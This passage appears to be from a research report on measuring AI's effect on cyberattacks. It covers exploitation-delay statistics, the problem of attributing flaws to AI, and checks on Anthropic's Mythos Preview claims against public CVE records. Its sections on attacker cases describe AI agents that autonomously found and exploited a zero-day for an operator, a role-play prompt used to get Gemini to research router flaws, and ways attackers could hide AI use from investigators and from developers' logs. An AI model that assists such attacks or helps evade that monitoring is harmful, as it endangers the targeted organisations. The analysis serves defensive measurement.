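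An analyst who excludes flaws from earlier years, as Rapid7 does, will find only short delays, because the slow cases among new flaws haven't happened yet. WithSecure makes a reasonable case for excluding older flaws, arguing that they reflect the state of security in the past and that leaving them out gives a better picture of the present.

### Right truncation

On 11 May 2026, the longest delay that could have been recorded for a flaw published on 1 January was 130 days. If attackers first exploit that flaw in 2028, its delay will be over two years, but in May 2026 it was missing from the data. This right truncation lowers both the recorded number of exploited flaws and their average delay, especially for the newest flaws.

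Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* provides a striking example. Zero Day Clock is a website that tracks the time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation. These are some of its figures from May 2026:

| Year of the CVE identifier | Exploited flaws | Mean delay in days | Exploited by publication day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 830 | 19% |
| 2021 | 486 | 304 | 31% |
| 2024 | 620 | 53 | 48% |
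| 2025 | 483 | 21 | 54% |
| 2026 | 44 | 2.4 | 68% |

Two errors in the data exaggerate the decline in time to exploitation, which makes attackers seem hundreds of times faster. Slow exploitation of the 2018 flaws has had about eight years to be discovered, compared with four months at most for the 2026 flaws. Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, also points out that almost nobody tracked exploitation in 2018, so the data miss many of that year's early attacks.

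The 2024 and 2025 rows show the effect of truncation. The share of flaws exploited by publication day rose from 48% to 54%, even though the number fell from about 298 to about 261. The share could rise because the 2025 total did not yet include many flaws that attackers will exploit later.

Incomplete data for recent years can pull the mean delay below zero when some delays are negative. StackHawk (2026) acknowledges that recent years are incomplete but argues that this can only pull the average toward zero. If attackers exploit four flaws 20 days before publication and six flaws 100 days after it, the mean delay is 52 days. An analyst who calculates it 30 days after publication sees only the first four flaws and gets minus 20 days.

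By September, Zero Day Clock was comparing each unfinished year with earlier years at the same point. This makes the comparison much fairer, though it doesn't show how many cases are still to come.

Insurers face a similar problem, because customers report some claims long after an accident. They estimate the missing claims with a reporting triangle, which also works for exploited flaws. The numbers below are invented and show what an analyst might know at the end of June 2026:

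| Flaws published in | Known to be exploited at the end of that half-year | Six months later | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 200 | 260 | 286 |
| July to December 2025 | 220 | 286 | |
| January to June 2026 | 240 | | |

The latest totals for the three cohorts are 286, 286 and 240, so exploitation seems to have fallen. But the newest cohort has had the least time. In the two older cohorts, the combined count grew from 420 to 546 in the first six months, a factor of 1.30. The oldest cohort then grew from 260 to 286, a factor of 1.10. The analyst applies these factors to the incomplete rows:

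July to December 2025: 286 × 1.10 = 315

January to June 2026: 240 × 1.30 × 1.10 = 343

After the correction, exploitation has risen by 20% over the year.

This method can mislead a forecaster studying AI, because it assumes new cohorts fill up at the same pace as old ones. If AI lets attackers exploit flaws sooner, more of the final total arrives early and the old factors are too large. With a first factor of 1.10 instead of 1.30, the newest cohort would reach only 290, which is barely an increase. Comparing just the first column (200, 220 and 240) avoids the assumption but can't distinguish more exploitation from faster exploitation.

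A rough correction is possible with VulnCheck's figures. Of the flaws it added to its list in 2025, 38% had evidence of exploitation within a month of publication. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of the CVEs from the first half of 2026 within a month. If those CVEs follow the same pattern, the total number exploited will eventually reach about 525.

*Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) forecasts how many "sightings" a new flaw will have over the next week. Sightings include published exploit code, scanner detections and reports of exploitation. The method starts from the typical pattern of past flaws and adjusts it as data on that flaw come in. With ten days of data, it made better forecasts than a similar method that had 30 days of data but ignored past flaws.

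Their worst model by far extrapolated a trend from a short series. That is a reason to distrust predictions that extend Zero Day Clock's downward trend, such as the one-minute average for 2028 that Jericho questions.

### What "minus seven days" means

The best-known statistic on attackers' speed is Mandiant's average "time to exploit", which is counted from the day a patch becomes available. A flaw that attackers first used ten days before the patch has a time to exploit of minus ten. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025.

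The average covers only flaws that Mandiant and Google know attackers have exploited. The 2023 set contained 138 flaws disclosed that year, of which attackers first used 97 as zero-days and 41 as n-days (Help Net Security, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*). Mandiant's definition of a zero-day excludes products that vendors no longer support (matthewnichols, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, 2024).

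Mandiant also removed 15 flaws from the 2023 average as statistical outliers. Including them would have raised the published average from five days to 47.

The average time from patch to exploitation combines zero-days and n-days, so it can fall when the share of zero-days rises, even if attackers get no faster at exploiting either kind. For example, if attackers exploit zero-days an average of 20 days before the patch and n-days an average of 40 days after it, the overall average for 60 zero-days and 40 n-days is four days after the patch. For 75 zero-days and 25 n-days, it is five days before the patch.

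Slow patching also lowers the average time to exploit. If a vendor takes three weeks longer to fix a flaw that is already under attack, the time to exploit for that flaw becomes 21 days more negative. Better investigations can also lower the average by uncovering earlier attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group noted in an older study that first exploitation dates are often unpublished and that some attacks probably began before the recorded date.

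Kutscher takes the negative average to mean that attackers "routinely" exploit flaws before a patch exists. That is reasonable for the flaws Mandiant tracks, since most are zero-days, but it is less true of exploited flaws in general. In VulnCheck's broader data for 2026, fewer than a quarter of the exploited flaws had evidence of exploitation by the day they were published.

Mandiant's average time to exploit could rise while attackers get faster. In Google Threat Intelligence Group's 2026 dataset, zero-days fell from about 76% of exploited flaws in 2025 to about 62% in the first eight months of 2026, because the number of exploited n-days grew so much. If Mandiant's next average covers a similar mix, it may move back above zero. Journalists could then report that attackers had slowed down, although Google thinks AI may be speeding them up.

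A measure limited to n-days avoids this problem. StackHawk cites Google figures that, of the already disclosed flaws that attackers went on to exploit, 12% were exploited within a day of the patch, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. The sample is small, as these percentages correspond to 5, 12 and 23 of the 41 n-days from 2023.

Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a more recent and apparently much higher figure from Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Rapid7 counts from disclosure rather than from the patch. If Rapid7 included only flaws disclosed during the quarter, no delay could have been longer than three months, which would also raise the percentage.

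A wrong starting date can make an n-day look like a zero-day. Zero Day Clock counts from the date in the NVD, and Tenable found that flaws took an average of 15 days to appear there. Suppose a vendor discloses a flaw on 1 March, attackers exploit it on 6 March and the NVD publishes it on 16 March. The calculated delay is minus ten days, although the attack came five days after disclosure. Jericho suspects that inaccurate dates help explain why Zero Day Clock counted 320 zero-days for 2024. VulnDB, the database Jericho works on, had 89, and Charrier and colleagues counted 78.

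### When to read each signal

The waiting times below are judgements based on these delays and on what happened after the Mythos Preview announcement. They are counted from when defenders get the model for records of defenders' work, and from when attackers get that model or an equally good one, which may be much later, for records of attacks.

| Signal | Clock starts with | First useful reading | Mostly complete |
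|---|---|---|---|
| Severe CVEs at major vendors | Defender access | 2 to 3 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Vendors' patch bulletins | Defender access | 3 to 6 months | About a year |
| Government alerts about AI-assisted attacks | Attacker access | 3 to 6 months | Never |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | Attacker access | 3 to 6 months | About a year |
| All exploited flaws from one half-year | Attacker access | About a year | 3 years or more |
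| Yearly zero-day counts | Attacker access | The first review after a full year | A further 1 to 2 years |
| Evidence of espionage | Attacker access | More than a year | Never |

CVE counts rise first because defenders can start looking for flaws before a model is publicly announced. In June, two months after the announcement, Epoch AI's count of severe flaws was far above its earlier range, although Epoch later revised its figures slightly. Vendors then need time to write and test fixes, and researchers often withhold details until a disclosure deadline. Microsoft's record month came in October, six months after the announcement.

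Flaws take longer to appear on exploited-vulnerability lists. More than a third of those that VulnCheck added to its list in 2025 had been public for over a year. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that published exploit code tended to appear at about the same time as exploitation, so it was not a reliable early warning.

Garrity's data end on 30 June 2026, 84 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had restricted access to the model at launch. The lists would probably have looked much the same whether or not the model could greatly help attackers. The first half-year that falls entirely after the announcement is July to December 2026. In February 2027, analysts can make a first count of how many CVEs published in that period were exploited within 31 days, but they can't count those exploited within a year until early 2028.

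## Tracing a vulnerability or an attack to AI

Even a complete list of exploited flaws would not show where AI helped the attackers. News reports often call an attack "AI-driven", which can mean that AI found the flaw, that AI wrote the exploit, or that the attack would not have happened without AI. Each claim needs different evidence, and only the last concerns cyber uplift.

An attack may involve AI at one step and not another. A defender's AI model may find a flaw that criminals then exploit by hand, or criminals may use a model to write an exploit for a flaw that a person found. Even criminals who use AI for both steps might have broken into the same organisation without it, through a different flaw or a stolen password.

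| Question | Most useful evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI find the flaw? | The finder's own account, or logs of the search | Researchers, vendors and AI developers |
| Did AI write the exploit? | Logs of the attacker's requests to a model, or failing that, the code itself | AI developers, and investigators who get into attackers' servers |
| Would the attack have happened without AI? | A comparison with similar attackers who don't use AI | Nobody, for a single attack |

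### Why CVE records don't show whether AI found a flaw

CVE records have no standard field for showing that AI discovered a flaw. The CVE catalogue exists so that people can be sure they are talking about the same flaw, and a defender can install a patch without knowing how someone found it.

The closest thing a CVE record has to a field for AI involvement is an optional "credits" section, where a CNA can name whoever found or reported the flaw. A CNA could credit an AI model there under the role "tool", but most CNAs leave the section empty. *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records* (Syed, 2026) found no credits in any of 570 GitHub records, although GitHub collects the names and shows them on its own advisory pages. Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel maintainer, replied that one reason for leaving credits out is the "squabbling" over who deserves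 them.

The NVD omits even the credits that CNAs supply, because its data format has no place for them. Syed traced 43 records with credits into the NVD, and none still had credits there.

Even with full credits, a researcher's name would not show whether the researcher used a model for every step, only to draft the report, or not at all.

The CVE Program held a public forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people registered. The published notes (CVE Program, 2026) record no discussion of a field for AI discovery. Participants talked mostly about workload, duplicate reports and false findings. They also ranked the record format among the areas that most needed work, but reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the program. Some asked for stability because they had few resources to spare.

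A new field would help only if people filled it in honestly. Some finders might hide their use of AI because maintainers have grown suspicious of AI-written reports. Companies that sell AI security tools would have an incentive to overstate it.

GCVE, a rival numbering scheme, already has an optional AI label. Its *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) lets publishers mark how much AI contributed to writing or analysing a record, but not whether AI found the flaw. If a model finds a flaw and a person writes it up, the correct label is "none".

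A planned trial could give analysts an indirect sign that AI found a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, leading AI companies would assign CVEs to flaws they discover. The listed requirements include human validation and reproducible evidence but no AI label. Each record would still name the CNA that assigned it, so analysts could count the records from AI companies. However, these companies would not be allowed to assign a CVE if the product's supplier is itself a CNA. Flaws they find in Windows or Chrome would therefore appear under Microsoft's or Google's name, and the count would mostly cover software from smaller suppliers.

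### VulnCheck's 14 out of 1,061

Without a standard field for recording AI discovery, researchers have to compile lists of AI-found flaws by hand. After the Project Glasswing announcement, VulnCheck began a list of flaws credited to Anthropic to see how much AI discovery would show up in public records. Garrity combined it with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, for a total of 1,061 flaws. VulnCheck KEV listed 14 of them, or 1.3%, as exploited. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 2.2%.

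Garrity compared this with VulnCheck's overall rate of 1.4% and concluded that AI-found flaws did not seem inherently more likely to be exploited. But the overall rate includes exploitation of older flaws. A better comparison is the share of new CVEs that attackers exploit, which is between 0.5% and 1.0% in VulnCheck's data. At those rates, attackers would have exploited 5 to 11 of the 1,061 flaws.

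Fourteen is slightly more than 11, but chance could easily explain the difference. The AI-credited flaws may also be in software that is more attractive to attackers than the software affected by the average CVE. But many of these flaws are recent, so attackers have had little time to use them and the count will probably grow.

The comparison group also contains flaws that AI found without anyone saying so. Suppose attackers exploit 2% of AI-found flaws and 1% of all others. If AI found half of the flaws in the comparison group, attackers would exploit 1.5% of that group, and the difference would look half as large as it is.

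A more basic limit is that the 1,061 flaws come from reports by researchers and defenders, so the 1.3% measures how often attackers use flaws that defenders found with AI. It is poor evidence about attackers' own use of AI, because the exploited list doesn't record how attackers found a flaw. If attackers had secretly used AI to find 100 of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, Garrity would still have counted 14 out of 1,061.

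The rate is hard to interpret even for flaws that defenders found. If it fell, attackers might have lost interest in such flaws, or users might have installed the patches before attackers could act.

### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) compared flaws that AI had probably discovered with flaws found by other means. According to Markovic, 50% of the AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run their own code on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of the others. GTIG's own risk ratings also differed:

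| GTIG risk rating | AI-found flaws | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

The published shares leave about the same remainder for higher ratings in both groups. AI-found flaws were much more likely to be medium risk instead of low risk, but apparently no more likely to be high risk. This matters because high-risk flaws seem to account for all the growth in exploitation that GTIG recorded in 2026.

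GTIG cautions that the difference is largely because research programmes point their AI agents at infrastructure software and access-control code, where serious flaws are more common.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 60% of flaws in server software allow remote code execution, compared with 20% of flaws in website plugins, no matter who finds them. If three-quarters of AI's finds are in server software and the rest in plugins, 50% of its finds will allow remote code execution. If only 15% of the other finds are in server software, 26% of those will. These numbers match GTIG's result exactly, even though AI in this example is no better than people at finding dangerous flaws in either kind of software. To rule this out, an analyst would have to compare AI and human finds within the same product.

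Publicity could exaggerate the difference too. According to Markovic, GTIG warns that public data undercount AI discoveries. Companies may be more likely to announce that an AI agent found a way to take over a server than a minor information leak, in which case the AI discoveries GTIG could identify would tend to be more serious than the ones it missed.

### The BeyondTrust flaw

CVE-2026-1731, the BeyondTrust flaw that Hacktron AI's agent found, is a clear case of AI discovery followed by real attacks. The CVE record is dated 6 February, and CISA added the flaw to its list on 13 February (Intruder, *CVE-2026-1731*, 2026). Greig reported that attackers were exploiting it within four days of disclosure. The groups that GTIG observed stole data and installed cryptocurrency miners.

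The description in the CVE record doesn't mention AI. Someone who read only that and CISA's entry would not learn how Hacktron AI found the flaw.

No public evidence shows whether AI wrote any of the exploits. Four days is fast, but attackers could move that quickly before today's models existed. Attackers exploited 29% of the n-days in Google's data for 2023 within a week of the patch.

Without Hacktron's agent, these attackers would probably not have known about the flaw in February, but they may have used no AI themselves. If so, the attacks are not an example of cyber uplift. A tally of "attacks involving AI" could include them without providing any evidence that AI made an attacker more capable.

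### Fake exploits and a real one

Exploit code sometimes looks AI-written, with long explanations and tidy formatting, but this doesn't show that the code works. VulnCheck's staff review exploit code published on sites such as GitHub. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that they reviewed more than 17,800 exploits and write-ups by mid-August 2026, compared with about 20,000 in all of 2025. The share of GitHub exploits they accepted fell from around 51% to about 45%.

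The most common reason for rejecting a project was that it contained no exploit. Many of these projects were AI-written summaries or empty placeholders. The second most common reason was AI-generated code that resembles an exploit but does nothing useful. People publish such code to attract attention or improve a résumé, among other reasons.

These fakes can distort other security data. Peterson warns that many commercial products treat any GitHub exploit as a sign of higher risk without checking it. If an analyst uses such a product to measure how soon exploits appear after disclosure, fake code can make attackers seem faster than they are. The number of apparently AI-written exploits is also misleading, because it can grow quickly even if models rarely write working ones.

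In a more serious case, GTIG uncovered an exploit in May 2026 and judged that a criminal group had used an AI model both to find the previously unknown flaw and to build the exploit. The Next Web explains that the kind of flaw was one reason to suspect AI. The program checked users' logins properly but contained a built-in exception that contradicted the check. Conventional scanners tend to miss such mistakes because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. A language model can infer what the developer intended and detect the contradiction.

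This reasoning makes AI involvement more likely but does not prove it, since skilled people also find logic errors by reading code. Google did not believe the group had used Google's model, Gemini, so Google's usage logs probably contained no direct record of the work. Another AI developer might have such a record, but if the group used a downloaded model, perhaps only the group has one.

The exploit is still better evidence about attackers than the 1,061 flaws on VulnCheck's combined list, because criminals built it for their own use. But The Next Web quotes Google as saying the group had a "strong record" of mass exploitation, so it would probably have attacked someone that year even without AI. The uplift is whatever the new exploit would have added to the group's usual methods, and nobody can measure that because Google appears to have stopped the attack. For the same reason, the flaw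 may never have appeared on an exploited-vulnerability list.

Attackers' requests to a model are more direct evidence of AI use than the style of their code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse flaws and check whether exploits worked. Another group, which Google suspects of links to China, tried to make Gemini research flaws in router software by telling it to act as an expert. Such requests show what the attackers wanted from AI, but not whether the answers were correct or whether the attackers used them against anyone.

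### An attacker's logs

A case from late 2026 is much better documented because the attacker made a mistake. On 10 September, Amazon's security staff found a control panel for Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents, on a publicly accessible server. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) explains that the panel had no password, so Amazon could read the operator's instructions and the agents' history.

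The operator chose the targets, which included several East Asian universities, and told the agents to gain control of a machine, but left the choice of methods to them. The agents found a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical scans, and began exploiting it within about 11 minutes. In a later session they gained full control of a university's server. Amazon was highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, meaning previously unknown, because it could find no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it.

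The logs show more firmly than the evidence in the other cases that AI agents found the flaw and worked out how to exploit it. Amazon was less sure who the operator was. It linked the campaign to China with moderate confidence, partly because of the language of the prompts and the time-zone settings, but it did not name a group or establish that a government was involved.

The agents also failed several times. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one attempt that took 148 actions over 16 hours and achieved nothing. In another, the agents spent more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, and none worked. An investigator who started from the compromised server might have missed these failures and overestimated the agents' reliability.

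The flaw was slow to appear in public records. The software's maintainers merged a fix on 19 October, but the CVE record did not appear until the week of 16 November. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), CISA added the flaw to its list on 23 November, 76 days after the attacks began. CISA's list has no field for AI involvement, so a count of its entries does not distinguish this zero-day from any other.

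If the operator had set a password, the flaw might have stayed unknown for longer. The universities might eventually have discovered the break-in and traced it to MONAI Label, but they would have struggled to show that AI agents had found the flaw without step-by-step guidance.

### Would the attack have happened anyway?

Even the Cairn logs are not enough to answer this question. A skilled person could plausibly have found the MONAI Label flaw without AI, particularly as the software requires no login by default. But the operator might not have had that skill, or might not have thought a labelling program worth hours of work. AI can provide uplift in either case, by supplying the missing expertise or by reducing the work enough to make marginal targets worth attacking.

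The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is cautious about attributing a rise in attacks to AI, and AI's effect on a single incident is no easier to judge. A detailed incident report can establish that an attacker used AI, but it does not show what the same attacker would have achieved without it.

GTIG judged that APT45's collection of exploits would be impractical to manage without AI. This is a direct claim about uplift, but it rests on the analysts' judgement rather than a comparison. CISA, by contrast, found that attackers with AI tools were using the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before. Both can be true if AI mainly increases how much attackers can do.

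Analysts could better estimate AI's effect by following several attacker groups over time. Suppose groups that adopt AI agents go from 10 victims a month to 25, while similar groups without them go from 10 to 15. If the adopters would also have reached about 15 without AI, then AI added about 10 victims a month. This estimate would be too high if the most ambitious groups adopted AI first, since their attacks might have grown faster anyway. Investigators would also need to know which groups use AI.

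### Will the evidence last?

That knowledge may become harder to get. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that two of the most informative sources, the traces left after an attack and AI developers' logs, could deteriorate.

Investigators now recognise AI use partly because attackers are careless. Malware may contact a language model during the attack, leftover files may show that someone used a coding agent, or commands may arrive faster than a person could type them. Attackers have reasons to hide these signs. They can delete the files and slow the commands down, and better models may do this for them.

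The essay predicts that attackers will move to downloaded models if these become about as cost-effective as commercial ones, if commercial safeguards become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best model available. Attacks that use downloaded models leave nothing in developers' logs. Attackers who keep using commercial models can split the work among models from several developers, so that no developer sees the whole attack.

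Greig reports that the FBI describes ARTEX as able to turn any large language model into a hacking tool. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed and criminal groups are increasingly adopting AI, including frameworks that coordinate several agents.

If investigators get worse at recognising AI use, the number of confirmed AI-assisted attacks can fall even as attackers use AI more. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 attacks a year. In the first year, attackers use AI in 200, and investigators recognise it in 30% of those, or 60. In a later year, attackers use AI in 400, but investigators recognise it in only 10%, or 40. The confirmed number has dropped by a third although actual use has doubled.

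These are predictions, and some evidence points the other way. The essay itself predicts that defenders will collect more data as AI-assisted attacks become more common, even if the most advanced ones get harder to detect. Attackers also keep making mistakes that have little to do with their models, such as leaving a control server open, which can expose them even if the model hides its traces on the victim's machine. Besides the open Cairn panel, the essay describes how the company Gambit Security got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions and project files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

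But operators who make such mistakes are probably less skilled than those who don't. Investigators may therefore understand careless attackers quite well and know little about the ones who gain the most from AI.

The essay proposes decoy machines that would attract AI agents and draw out information about them. Because defenders would control the decoys, they could record an agent's behaviour from the first contact, without waiting for its operator to make a mistake. But like VulnCheck's existing decoys, they would probably miss an operator who gives an agent a short list of universities to target.

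## Comparing Anthropic's Mythos claims with the public record

Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 provides the best opportunity so far to check an AI developer's claims against security records. Anthropic made specific statements about the model and later published a running count of the model's findings. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity compared that count with the CVE catalogue several times during the year, and the UK AI Security Institute tested the model.

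### What Anthropic claimed in April

Anthropic announced Mythos together with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model. Eleven large organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, joined at launch, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

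Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. Carlini and colleagues added that professional reviewers had given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. They wrote that if that rate held, the remaining findings would include over a thousand additional critical flaws.

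Anthropic also made claims about Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model wrote working exploits 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which would normally help contain such an attack. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Cheng and colleagues later called this ability to write exploits one of the main reasons for restricting access to the model.

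Anthropic also made forecasts, none with a number or a date. It expected similar abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and warned that attacks could become much more frequent and destructive without safeguards. Carlini and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition.

### From one CVE to a public ledger

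About a week after the launch, VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue for "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, but only one, CVE-2026-4747 in the FreeBSD operating system, was explicitly tied to Glasswing.

Many of the 40 were probably unrelated to Mythos Preview. Of these, 28 were in Firefox, and 22 of those dated from 24 February, when Anthropic was reporting Firefox flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. But a search this early could not do much to confirm or refute the April claims, because Anthropic had said that over 99% of its findings were still unpatched and that it would not publish details of the unpatched ones.

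On 22 May Anthropic opened a dashboard with totals and a ledger with one entry per finding. Until the disclosure period ends, most entries contain only a hash, a date and perhaps a severity rating. The dashboard's use of "disclosed" confused some readers. As Openwall (2026) pointed out, it means that Anthropic has told the maintainers privately, not that the flaw is public.

| 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched (dashboard) | Marked "fixed" (ledger) | CVEs credited to Anthropic | Of those, known to be exploited |
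|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April | – | – | – | – | 40 | – |
| Late May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 27 | – | – |
| Late July | 23,019 | – | – | – | 126 | 1 |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,300 | 421 | 202 | – | – |
| Early November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 | 442 | 2 |

The July row became the best-known evidence against Anthropic. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared the 23,019 findings with 126 published CVEs and one exploited flaw, in the publishing software Ghost. He also noted that Anthropic had added nothing to the ledger since May, although more than 150 findings had passed the deadline in its own disclosure policy. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) cautioned that Glasswing had begun only in April.

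### How 37,966 candidates became 629 patches

The gap between the largest and smallest numbers looks damning, but it has several causes. Some of it is delay, which will shrink with time. Some of it is doubt about whether the findings were real, new or serious. These are the figures from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings | What limits the number |
|---|---|---|
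| Candidates | 37,966 | Computing power and the number of projects scanned |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | Reviewers' time |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | False findings |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Staff time, and flaws that someone had already reported |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | Maintainers' willingness to check reports themselves |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Maintainers' time |
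| Patched | 629 | Maintainers' time and their view of the flaw |
| CVE records issued | 230 | Maintainers' choice to request one |

A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model has found, before anyone has checked it, so not all of the 37,966 candidates will be real vulnerabilities or lead to patches. The candidates also come from several Claude models, not only Mythos Preview.

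The biggest drop, from candidates to reviewed findings, is mostly due to delays in review. Six outside firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious, so the unreviewed candidates may well be confirmed at a lower rate.

The 94.2% can also include findings that don't lead to a new fix. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a finding counts as a true positive even if someone already knew about the flaw or the maintainer doesn't plan to fix it. Suppose the firms confirm ten findings, but maintainers already know about two and don't plan to fix another three because they consider them harmless in practice. The true positive rate is 100%, although only five will lead to a new fix.

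Reporting is slow too. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity. It has sped up by sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them, and these made up 63% of all reports by November. But between 22 May and 2 November, the number of candidates still grew by about 91 a day, while the number of reports grew by about 21. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated in June that the backlog at that time would take 2.4 years to clear.

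The low number of patches is harder to explain by delay alone. Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, 967 would still have had no known patch more than five months later, well past the usual 90-day deadline. Some of the 967 were probably duplicates or reports that Anthropic later withdrew. Maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it, and may have left some unfixed because they lacked the time or decided that they did not matter. The dashboard doesn't show how many fall into each group.

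The evidence counts most clearly against Anthropic on severity. The 89% agreement from April did not hold up in a larger sample. Anthropic reported that by late May reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings the model rated high or critical, and agreed that 1,094 of them (62%) were. The gap was wider when maintainers did the rating. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but the outside firms had no such reason and also gave lower ratings.

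### What curl and Mozilla found

Two projects that examined the findings closely reached very different conclusions. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data transfer program included in many other products. In the spring he received five findings that Mythos Preview had marked as confirmed. Review showed that one was a low-severity vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more advanced flaws than the AI tools the project had used before.

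A second batch of reports did no better. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by 6 November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) states that, of the 34 reports curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low-severity vulnerabilities and nine awaited a decision. Curl had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 reports it had judged.

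VulnCheck cites the curl result as a reason to question the 94.2% true positive rate. But that rate covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed, and the curl reports seem to have come through Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The curl result is better evidence that unreviewed findings can be much less reliable, at least in a program that other tools have already searched thoroughly.

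Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is more than ten times the number Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although it found no entirely new classes of flaw.

Both accounts can be accurate. Curl is small, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. Firefox is far larger, and Mozilla's own staff worked on the findings and could fix what they confirmed. A forecaster who relied on only one account could conclude that the model was barely an improvement (from curl's) or expect a tenfold jump everywhere (from Mozilla's).

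### Was the launch overhyped?

By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two. Garrity argued that such small numbers did not match the danger Anthropic had described, that fixes had stalled, and that the work of checking findings was shifting to volunteers.

The exploitation figure only weakly supports this charge. Two cases out of 442 is 0.45%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%, which includes the usual rate for new CVEs. Glasswing could also have kept the rate low by getting flaws fixed before attackers could use them.

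The claim that fixes had stalled relies on the wrong number. VulnCheck counted ledger entries marked "fixed", which rose by only 15 between September and November, while the dashboard's count of patched findings rose by 208, from 421 to 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's and Anthropic's figures, explains that the 629 includes every reported finding for which the maintainer has released a fix. The ledger may lag because Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing details.

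In Anthropic's ledger, "duplicate" means that two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same flaw. VulnCheck mistook the 1,654 duplicates for a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. The duplicates are still a problem for Anthropic, because they made up 23% of the ledger's entries and the total of 37,966 candidates may contain many more. In November Anthropic lowered three of its published totals to account for duplicates and withdrawn findings.

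Others sometimes find the same flaws before Anthropic reports them. In September Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The security company AISLE had found one OpenSSL flaw and provided a fix well before Anthropic's report. These cases confirm that the flaws were real, but also show that finding them did not require Mythos Preview.

Anthropic made its main defence in May, when it called publicly disclosed flaws a "lagging indicator" of what its models could do. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90-day period had only just begun, some maintainers fixed flaws without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason was convincing in May but much less so by November. Maintainers have confirmed the third, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Poireault asked Anthropic to comment on VulnCheck's November analysis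 but received no reply before publication.

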